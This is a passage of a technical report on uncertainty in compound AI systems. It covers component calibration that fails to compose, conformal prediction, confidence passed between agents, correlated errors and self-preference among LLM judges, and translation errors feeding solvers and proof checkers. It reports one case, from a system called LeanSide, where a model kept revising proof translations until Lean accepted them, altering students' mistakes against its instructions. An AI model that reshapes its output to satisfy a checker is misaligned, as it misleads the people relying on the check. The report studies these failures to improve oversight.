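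A high ECE can also reflect underconfidence, because the measure counts gaps in both directions. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 91% of the CLEVR questions correctly, so even 100% confidence in every answer would have produced an ECE of only 9 points. The reported 33.2 points must come mainly from correct answers with low confidence, or from a fault in how the test recorded confidence. The same arithmetic rules out overconfidence as the sole explanation for that model's ECE on five of the other twelve benchmarks, although Xiao and colleagues present overconfidence as the main problem.

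Dang and colleagues found that the stated confidence of the closed model GPT-4o had an ECE of 6.0 points on MMBench and 21.7 on MMStar. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 54.9 points on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. That last figure is doubtful because the other scores reported for the same test imply that GPT-4o got only about a fifth of the questions right, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B got about four fifths. GPT-4o's answers may have been misread during scoring.

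The frontier models of 2026 differ in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for information before they answer. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the best-calibrated, Claude Opus 4.6, was consistently underconfident.

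Neither test used images. The closest evidence for leading models with images comes from Asadi and colleagues, who found that the models describe pictures they were not given without any sign of doubt. That experiment did not compare stated confidence with accuracy. So there is good evidence that small open models are overconfident on hard visual questions, but this is largely untested for the leading models of late 2026. An insurer would have to compare its photo model's confidence with its accuracy on its own customers' photographs, including poor-quality ones.

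## Why reliable confidence in each part does not make the whole reliable

Suppose the insurer's two models each report reliable confidence. The photo model describes the damage correctly in 90% of claims, the cost model does its own step correctly in 90%, and each reports 90% confidence. Both steps are right in 90% of claims if the models fail on the same claims, 81% if their failures are unrelated, and 80% if they never fail on the same claim. The range widens with more components. Ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time could all succeed together in anything from 50% to 95% of cases, and you can't tell which from the ten separate figures.

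### The term that neither component reports

*Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to avoid a moving obstacle. One component estimates the obstacle's position $p$ and another its velocity $v$. The robot needs the obstacle's position $H$ seconds from now, $p_H = p + Hv$. The errors in the two estimates, $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_v$, are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$. Each component is calibrated because it reports its own standard deviation correctly, so its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

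The error in the predicted position is $\epsilon_p + H\epsilon_v$. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\epsilon_p + H\epsilon_v) = \sigma_p^2 + (H\sigma_v)^2 + 2\rho H\,\sigma_p\sigma_v$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, a number from −1 to 1. If the position estimate tends to be too far ahead when the velocity estimate is too fast, $\rho$ is positive and the errors add up. If it tends to be too far behind in that case, $\rho$ is negative and they partly cancel. The last term depends on the errors of both components, so neither component reports it. If a robot treats the components as independent, it sets $\rho$ to zero and drops the term.

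Baral uses $\sigma_p = 0.30$ m, $\sigma_v = 0.20$ m/s and $H = 3$ s. The first two terms are then 0.09 and 0.36, and the third is $0.36\rho$. Without the third term, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.45} = 0.67$ m, and the robot's 95% interval extends 1.31 m to either side of the prediction. How often that interval contains the obstacle depends on the true correlation:

| Correlation $\rho$ | True standard deviation (m) | Actual coverage of the "95%" interval |
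|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.35 | 99.98% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 92.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 86.5% |

Baral proves that no rule that uses only the components' separate uncertainties can be calibrated for every dependence between their errors. The components can output the same uncertainties in two situations where their errors depend on each other differently, so that the predicted position has a different error distribution in each. The rule has the same input both times, so it returns the same distribution, which must be wrong in at least one of the situations.

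The proof doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. That assumption only makes the size of the mistake easy to calculate. The missing term was already known. As Baral points out, Kalman filters, a standard method for tracking moving objects, routinely include it. It gets left out when separate teams or suppliers build the components and each component passes on only its own uncertainty.

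The same thing happens with yes-or-no outcomes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that each succeed half the time and are each assigned 50% confidence. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss, the true rate is 50% when both need heads, and zero when one needs heads and the other tails. *VX-One* (2026), a paper on security alerts, concludes that even if two components both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, this sets no useful limit on the calibration error of a decision that combines them.

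*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that the average of two perfectly calibrated scores can be miscalibrated. Suppose half of all suspicious claims are fraudulent, and two calibrated models each give a claim an 80% probability of fraud. The average, 80%, is correct if the models rely on the same evidence. If they rely on unrelated evidence, each contributes odds of 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. The remedy is to keep both scores and learn from past outcomes how often claims with each combination of scores were fraudulent.

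### What the missing term does to a robot

Baral also simulated a robot that drives six metres at 1 m/s while an obstacle crosses its path. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot predicts where the obstacle will be, then continues if the estimated collision risk is below 5% and waits otherwise. Baral ran 30,000 trials for each setting, using the same simulated worlds and errors for every way of combining the uncertainties. In the table, collisions are per 10,000 trials and waiting is the average number of steps the robot stood still.

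| How the robot treats the correlation | Collisions, $\rho = 0.9$ | Waiting, $\rho = 0.9$ | Collisions, $\rho = -0.9$ | Waiting, $\rho = -0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes there is none | 39.7 | 12.4 | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| Knows the true value | 8.7 | 14.9 | 164.0 | 6.7 |
| Estimates it from 1,000 cases | 7.7 | 15.4 | 160.3 | 6.7 |
| Assumes the worst | 7.3 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

With a correlation of 0.9, ignoring the dependence made collisions more than four times as frequent. With a correlation of −0.9, the robot that ignored the dependence collided far less often than the one that knew the true value. Baral attributes this to excessive caution. The robot that ignored the dependence overestimated the risk and waited, while the other used more of the 5% risk its designers had allowed. Better calibration therefore doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because it brings the actual risk closer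 to the limit the operator chose. An operator who finds 164 collisions too many has to lower that limit.

The experiment simulates two components with normally distributed errors and involves no real robot. It also uses extreme correlations. At a correlation of 0.3, coverage falls by about three percentage points rather than nine. The simulation shows how hidden dependence can cause accidents, but not how strongly the errors of real components depend on each other.

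### Measuring the dependence or assuming the worst

One remedy is to measure the missing term, which is how the two components' errors vary together (their joint covariance). An engineer can calculate it by running both components on the same cases and comparing their estimates with the true values. In Baral's simulation, 250 cases were enough to bring coverage within two percentage points of 95% in over 92% of attempts. With 1,000 cases, nearly all attempts succeeded.

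That takes little effort, but only one number was missing. Ten components have 45 pairs of errors, and pairwise correlations are enough only if the errors are jointly normal. Baral considers it impractical to estimate the full joint distribution for an object detector that feeds a learned trajectory predictor. Someone also has to collect matching errors from all the components, which neither model supplier in the claims assistant could do alone because neither has the other's output.

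A worst-case bound requires no joint data. The variance is largest when $\rho = 1$, and the standard deviation is then simply

$$\sigma_{\text{worst}} = \sigma_p + H\sigma_v = 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90 \text{ m}$$

An interval of this width covers at least 95% of outcomes whatever the correlation. However, at a correlation of −0.9, the interval is about two and a half times as wide as necessary, and the robot waited for more than twice as many steps as the one that knew the true correlation. If engineers can justify assuming that the correlation is at most 0.5, the bound falls to 0.79 m. The bound protects only against unknown dependence, so the combined interval can still be too narrow if a component understates its own uncertainty.

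### Calibrating the final output directly

The third remedy is to treat the whole system as one predictor and compare its final output with what happened. The standard method is split conformal prediction, which turns past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The example below follows the procedure in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) and applies it to the claims assistant, using invented figures.

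1. The insurer sets aside 199 closed claims that nobody has used to train or adjust any component.
2. It runs each claim through the complete system and records the absolute difference between the estimated and the final repair cost. This is the claim's score.
3. It sorts the $n$ scores from smallest to largest. For a coverage of $1-\alpha$, it takes the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% coverage, that is the 180th of the 199 scores, say €620.
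4. For each new claim, it reports the system's estimate plus or minus €620.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full proof, which uses ranks. If the new claim is of the same kind as the other 199, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The error is at most €620 if it takes one of the first 180 places, and the chance of that is at least 180 in 200, or 90%.

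This argument doesn't require normal errors, independent components or well-calibrated models. The 199 measured errors already include the effect of any dependence between the photo model and the cost model. Baral's proof rules out only methods that start from the separate uncertainties, so it doesn't apply here.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old claims and the new one must not change how probable the data are. A storm that brings in hundreds of unusual claims breaks this assumption. A supplier's update to the photo model also breaks it, because the recorded errors then come from a different system, and the insurer has to recalibrate. Closed claims automatically become training data for the claims assistant, but *Theoretical Foundations* explains that the simplest justification of the method assumes training data independent of the calibration cases.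 The insurer would therefore have to keep some closed claims out of the training set permanently.

The coverage is also an average over all claims. If 80% of claims are for cars and their intervals cover 95% of final costs, while the other 20% are for roofs and their intervals cover 70%, overall coverage is 90%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) makes this point about groups of people in surveys. The remedy is to check or calibrate each important group separately, which requires enough closed claims from each group.

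A single interval for the final output does not show which component caused the uncertainty. For two-stage systems, *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling* (2025) attributes parts of the interval to each stage.

### When the intermediate results have to be right too

The insurer may have to show a customer the damage description as well as the final estimate, and want both to be reliable. If it calibrates three stages separately to 90% coverage and their failures are independent, all three are covered in only $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ of cases.

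A cautious solution allows each of the three stages a third of the permitted failures and calibrates it at 96.7%. The chance that at least one stage fails is then at most 10%, however the failures depend on one another. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes a less conservative method, which gives every stage a score, keeps only the largest score for each case, and applies split conformal prediction to these maxima. All the scores are below a common threshold exactly when the largest one is, so the guarantee for the largest score covers the whole chain. The scores have to be on comparable scales, or one stage will determine the threshold almost alone.

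Kotte tested this on a system that finds names in news text, links them to entries in a database and assigns each a type. The target was 90%. Calibrating each stage separately covered all three stages in 86.5% of cases, compared with 93.4% for the cautious solution and 96.4% for Kotte's method.

These figures are weaker evidence than the theorem. Kotte calculated the scores from the labels that the models predicted, so a case counts as covered when the models are confident enough, whether or not they are right. When the target was 80%, coverage was only 76.6%. The 96.4% is also odd, because under the theorem, coverage can't exceed 90.1% unless many scores are tied. An insurer that uses the method should calculate its scores from verified results.

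### How a confidence signal changes between components

The robot's components both report standard deviations of known quantities. In systems built on language models, one component may pass on a token probability, another a checker's score, and a third a phrase such as "probably cracked". Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on how such signals pass through a system in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*. They argue that the problem is often first with what a signal means, and only then with its numerical accuracy.

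Suppose the photo model gives the word "cracked" a probability of 90%, and 90% is the right figure. Three things can go wrong before the insurer pays the claim:

- The software converts the number to the label "high confidence", which it also uses for 75%. Xia and colleagues call this semantic drift: the signal has a new form and no longer carries the same information.
- The cost model treats the label as confidence in the whole description, including any damage that the description leaves out. This is object drift, because a signal about one thing now serves as a signal about another.
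- The insurer introduced the label to help staff decide which claims to read first, but someone later uses it to approve payments automatically. This is role mismatch. A signal that is good enough for sorting a queue may be too weak for deciding whether to pay.

The original 90% stays perfectly calibrated throughout, so a test of the photo model would find nothing wrong.

Xia and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a signal can have an effect. In their example, an employee asks a company policy assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for buying a laptop. At the first level, within a single request, the model has some internal confidence in its draft answer. At the second, software stores a version of that confidence and uses it to decide whether to send the question to a human reviewer. At the third, the signal leaves the technical system. The assistant warns the employee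 that the policy documents seem incomplete, and a series of such warnings may enter a record that auditors consult to judge whether the assistant is suitable for questions about contractors at all, rather than whether one answer was right.

Auditors can't later recover information lost between components. Yet Xia and colleagues found that research is most developed at the first level and least developed at the third, where people and organisations act on the signals. They recommend that the interface between components record what a signal refers to and what it is suitable for. More informative signals, such as probability ranges, make this harder, because the receiving component has to be able to use them.

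There is no general guarantee that confidence stays reliable along such a path. According to Xia and colleagues, nobody has established the conditions under which a signal remains calibrated after a system combines it with others, or still refers to the right thing after a handoff. Existing guarantees apply within one mathematical description of an agent, but a compound system mixes kinds of signal that have no common description. Baral's proof shows that no future guarantee can rest on the components' separate confidences alone. It will also need either information about how the components depend on one another or measurements of the final result.

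### An experiment on passing confidence between agents

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, tested whether passing on confidence helps a system of language models. In their basic arrangement, one agent searches for evidence and answers part of a question. It passes its answer, the evidence and its estimated probability of being right to a second agent, which can search further before answering the full question. The researchers trained both agents to give correct answers and calibrated probabilities, and trained the second agent to use the probability it received.

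They then changed only that probability, either hiding it or replacing it with a random number. Each cell shows the accuracy of the final answer in per cent, then the Brier score of the final confidence (lower is better).

| Probability passed on | Questions, one report | Questions, two reports | Review of logic answers | Review of maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 59.0 / 0.195 | 61.5 / 0.194 | 76.6 / 0.149 | 78.7 / 0.082 |
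| Hidden | 50.0 / 0.304 | 55.0 / 0.325 | 76.3 / 0.224 | 77.4 / 0.165 |
| Random | 49.3 / 0.306 | 54.8 / 0.358 | 73.9 / 0.247 | 73.1 / 0.262 |

The second agent used the probability, and removing it made the system's final confidence less reliable on every task. When the second agent reviewed a complete solution, it could assess the content directly, so removing the probability barely affected accuracy. Replacing the probability with a random number did more harm than removing it.

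The nine-point drop in the first column probably overstates the value of passing on confidence, because the second agent had been trained to use a confidence number. A fairer comparison is with two agents trained without one. They got 47.5% right, compared with 50.5% for a single trained agent, so adding a second agent without any signal of reliability lowered accuracy. The full method raised accuracy to 59.0%, although it also changed other parts of the training.

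Fan and colleagues also tried longer chains without further training. With three handoffs, the Brier score was 0.174, compared with 0.674 for agents that passed on no confidence. But the system answered only 20% of these questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 20% would have scored slightly better, at 0.161. The final confidence still helped rank answers, since a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one about 76% of the time.

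All the agents started from the same base model, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions had clear right answers. The method also requires access to the models' parameters, so the insurer couldn't apply it to closed models from two suppliers.

### Confidence over many steps

Agents without this training can lose calibration during a task. Lin and colleagues asked four models after every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. Two models answered HotpotQA questions, which require searching several documents, in at most six steps. The other two did simulated household tasks from ALFWorld in at most 50 steps. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive figure means overconfidence.

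| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in their runs, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 observations. One reason is that successful runs tend to finish early, so most of those still going will fail, and the models' confidence doesn't fall enough to reflect this. Averaging over all steps hides the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, a single correction fitted to all steps together reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

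A common shortcut is to multiply the confidences of the individual steps. If errors at different steps are dependent, the product can be wrong even when it uses the true success rate of each step. For Qwen3.5-9B's runs in ALFWorld, the product predicted that 49% would get through 20 steps without a wrong move, but 62% did. For 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%. The prediction was too pessimistic because every step in a run has to succeed, and errors that cluster in a few runs leave more of the others intact. Positive dependence made Baral's robot overconfident instead, because the robot adds its errors together and errors in the same direction make the total worse.

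Miscalibrated confidence in the individual steps can matter much more than dependence between them. In a separate experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found a measurable positive correlation between errors in only one of four conditions. In that condition, accumulated overconfidence shifted the product by 47 percentage points, while dependence shifted it by about 5. Calibrating each component is therefore still worthwhile, though it can't guarantee the result.

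A product of step confidences also shrinks with every step, so it can appear to detect failures only because failed runs are longer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) checks for this by replacing the real confidences with random numbers. The influence of length varied between benchmarks. The same paper reports that agents based on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with an ECE between 24 and 66 points.

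Several methods try to track uncertainty through a run instead of multiplying it. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at steps that matter more for the outcome, and UProp separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from uncertainty carried over from earlier steps. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) estimates the chance of success from the token probabilities of the entire run rather than from the last action alone.

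Lin and colleagues didn't test these methods, but their results suggest that a confidence score for a multi-step system should at least predict success better than the number of steps taken so far. On ALFWorld, the step count ranked successful runs above failed ones about 76% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence and 29% for Llama-3.1-8B's.

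## Checking one model with another model or with fixed rules

A checking model reviews each of the claims assistant's estimates, and a rule engine enforces the policy's limits, so the assistant doesn't rely only on the cost model's confidence. The checking model's usefulness depends mainly on whether it fails on the same claims as the models it checks.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the system takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, all three are right in $0.8^3 = 51.2\%$ of cases and exactly two are right in $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 38.4\%$, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the models always fail on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

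Voting can be less accurate than using a single model. If there are three models and each pair fails together on a different 10% of the questions, each model is right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a checker passes every right one. If the checker misses 10% of the wrong answers, it passes 820 answers, of which 97.6% are right. If it misses 60%, it passes 920, of which 87.0% are right. A checker that caught 90% of errors in a supplier's test may catch a much smaller share in use, because the test errors may have come from models unlike the one it now checks.

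### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer to 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

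Even unrelated models would choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Part of the agreement therefore comes from the questions. Whatever the cause of the agreement, a plausible wrong answer can still win a majority vote.

Studies from 2026 measured what this does to voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decide how one sentence relates to another: whether it follows, contradicts or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli then converted the average correlation between the models' errors, $\bar\phi$, into a number of independent votes:

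$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

With $k = 9$ models and a mean correlation of $\bar\phi = 0.391$, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72%. People disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. Even where at least 80% of the people agreed, however, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

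Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found much the same with images. Seventeen models from eight families answered questions about pictures, and together they were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, errors correlated at 0.67 between models in the same family and 0.53 between models in different families. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between different architectures on college-level questions, so the strength of the correlation depends on the models and the task.

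In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on far fewer. The table compares the percentage of questions each panel answered correctly with that of its best member.

| Study | Task | Panel's vote | Best single model |
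|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, 9 models | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Choosing the better of two replies | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | Legal questions | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Bugaud, 17 models, votes weighted by accuracy | Questions about images (VQAv2) | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Bugaud, 17 models, votes weighted by accuracy | Questions about images (GQA) | 64.0 | 64.3 |

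The comparison is slightly unfair to the panels, because the researchers picked the best model after scoring all the models. An operator would need test questions with known answers to do the same.

### What combining answers can and cannot add

A system that selects one of its models' answers, whether by vote, router or cascade, is wrong whenever all of them are wrong. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed $1 - \beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured $\beta$ for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Some of those problems might have a faulty answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

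Correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. They can't determine $\beta$ because they don't measure how often three or more models fail together. For example, if three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair, all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 0% to 4% of cases. An operator who wants to know the ceiling has to run all the models on the same questions and count how often they all fail.

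On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time. Picking a correct model whenever there was one would have raised that to 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to use for each question, and none closed more than a small part of that gap. One used a language model that received a summary of every model's strengths, but it chose the same model every time.

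Some systems merge several outputs into a new one instead of selecting one, so Chen's ceiling doesn't apply to them. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, ask when this lets a system produce something that no single prompt could get from the same model. In their mathematical model, a designer gives copies of one model different instructions and merges the results. There are two obstacles: the model can't produce every combination of qualities, and instructions are too coarse to request every combination that it can produce. They prove that merging helps only if it works in at least one of these ways:

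- *Feasibility expansion* yields an output that the model cannot produce. Suppose a model always mixes good content with one of two kinds of error. Write its outputs as $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, where the last number is the amount of good content. Keeping only what both outputs share gives $(0, 0, 1)$, which is free of errors.
- *Support expansion* joins qualities that the separate outputs lack, as when one copy lists papers on computing and another lists papers on economics.
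- *Binding set contraction* starts from outputs at the limit of what the model can do and merges them into one away from that limit. The model could have produced the merged output, but no available instruction would have elicited it.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the paper gives a stricter condition that is necessary and sufficient. It follows that if models had no capability limits, keeping only what several outputs share would never add anything, though combining different parts could still help if the instructions were too coarse.

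The researchers illustrated this by asking one copy of GPT-4o-mini for papers on computer science theory and another for papers on economics, then joining the lists. About 43% of the combined list concerned complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics, and no single prompt built from the two broad subjects came close to that balance. But a single copy produced a balanced list when the prompt named the two narrow topics, so the advantage of using two copies had come from the vagueness of the original prompts.

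The theory assumes that a given instruction always produces the same output, so it doesn't cover voting over repeated random answers. It does imply that a second copy of the cost model would add nothing as a checker if it had the same instructions and information.

### Models as judges

A checking model usually has to decide whether an answer is right without knowing the right answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges are more lenient with models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with

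$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree 65% of the time by chance. If they agree 80% of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.42.

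The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions, once as multiple choice and once for a free-text answer. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers without an answer key. Models that were more similar to a judge got higher marks from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models might both earn higher marks and resemble a good judge, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but was still statistically significant for all nine. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had got only 41% right in the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

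A model may overrate others from its own developer because they share its mistakes, rather than out of favouritism. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, a wrong answer counted as right if the key contained the same mistake. This overrated weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the model that supplied the key. It also underrated stronger models, because the key marked their right answers wrong wherever it was wrong itself.

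For image descriptions, which have no single right answer, the evidence points more towards a real preference. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 multimodal models write captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written captions for comparison and once without. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model's captions scored overall, the researchers found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption describing a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture, while most other judges scored that caption below their average.

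Some models also favoured models related to them. LLaVA-1.5 gave high scores to two later LLaVA models, one of which reuses LLaVA-1.5's connecting layer and training data. A buyer who chooses a checker by brand name may not know that it shares components or training data with the model it checks.

A judge model that is given the image may not use it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) links judges' reliance on text to a tendency to put too much weight on how informative an answer is. An insurer that gave the checking model the photographs would have to test whether the model's verdicts change when a description mentions damage that the photograph doesn't show.

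Agreement among several judges is a confidence signal, and it needs calibrating like any other. In Kohli's first test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on 90.9% of the unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. An operator can use unanimity to decide which cases need a human check, provided that the operator estimates the accuracy of unanimous verdicts by counting past cases, not by multiplying the judges' separate error rates.

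Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors, but these more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes.

### What rules, solvers and proof checkers guarantee

A correctly written rule holds in every case, which none of these judges can guarantee. If the policy's maximum is €10,000, the claims assistant never pays more, however badly its models fail. But the rule engine doesn't check the cost estimate. Suppose a repair costs €2,600, and the cost model estimates €1,800 because the damage description omits a headlamp. With an excess of €300, the rule engine applies its rules correctly and authorises €1,500, which is €800 too little.

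Solvers and proof checkers don't check whether the formal statements they are given match the original problem. A solver works out what follows from those statements, and a proof checker verifies that each step of a proof is valid. In a hybrid system, a learned model often has to translate ordinary language into the statements first. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives examples of faulty translations, in which the model drops a "for all", invents a premise, or writes "like" in one statement and "likes" in another, which the solver treats as two unrelated relations. The operator will notice a translation that doesn't run, but if it runs and encodes the wrong problem, the solver returns a valid answer to that problem without any error.

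Legal texts add the problem of unstated assumptions. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found translation to be the main bottleneck in legal reasoning with a solver. Language models reasoning alone were more accurate, but partly because they filled gaps with assumptions that the text didn't support. The solver often found that a conclusion didn't follow because a necessary assumption was missing. When the translating model supplied such assumptions itself, they became part of the solver's input, and the solver couldn't detect that they were unsupported.

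A system that translates proofs for a checker can be least reliable on the incorrect steps that the checker is meant to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't fit. Lean rejected the translation, so the system revised it until Lean accepted it, correcting the student's mistake even though the prompt had told the model to preserve mistakes.

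### Measuring errors in translation

The translation step has been hard to measure because one sentence can have several correct formal versions. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a system based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The system could search for definitions and revise its work after error messages. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each translation meant the same as the original. Three human experts then reviewed every translation that Lean had accepted but the two models had not.

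| Outcome | Statements |
|---|---|
| Lean rejected the translation, or there was none | 29 |
| Lean and both judges accepted it | 131 |
| Lean accepted it, the judges did not, and most experts found a real error | 54 |
| Lean accepted it, the judges did not, but most experts found it faithful | 13 |

Of the 198 translations that Lean accepted, at least 54, or 27%, had the wrong meaning. An expert also checked 70 of the 131 that both judges had accepted and found three wrong. If that rate applies to all 131, about 60 of the 198, or 30%, were wrong. Lean's error messages accounted for most of the increase in accepted translations, but nearly half of those extra translations failed the test of meaning. As in *LeanSide*, revising a translation until the checker accepts it doesn't ensure that it keeps the original meaning.

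Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 judged translations that each model had produced in a single attempt without tools. It accepted its own translations for 21% of the statements, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 for 83% each. A further review covered the 54 outputs from the two newer models that Lean had accepted but GPT-5.2 had rejected, and found only four real translation errors. However, the reviewers were also language models, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, was reviewing some of its own work. The researchers had validated the review against human verdicts, but on the older system's translations. The review also didn't look for wrong translations that the judge had accepted.

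Most of the remaining rejections were mistakes by the judge, which is expected as models improve. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it rejects 180 wrong answers and 40 right ones. If only 20 are wrong, it rejects 18 wrong answers and 49 right ones, so staff who review its rejections will mostly find right answers.

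Another way to test a translation is to translate it back. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a system that turns a text into formal statements, turns those back into ordinary language, and formalises the result again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This needs no reference answer. But if the first translation omits a condition, the later ones can reproduce the omission, and the two versions will still match.

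The guarantee is strongest when a person writes or checks the formal statement. A machine-checked proof then establishes exactly that statement, however unreliable the model that found the proof was.

### Choosing checkers that fail differently

A checker whose errors correlate with those of the model it checks is less useful, but it usually still helps. Even with the checker that missed 60% of wrong answers, 87% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 80% before checking. An operator can also choose models whose errors overlap less, although choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee this. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel fell from the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. The most strongly correlated pair of judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

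Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the overlap without any questions that have known answers. They collect two models' replies to the same open-ended prompts and test how well the replies compress together:

$$d = \frac{L_{\text{both}} - L_{\text{short}}}{L_{\text{long}}}$$

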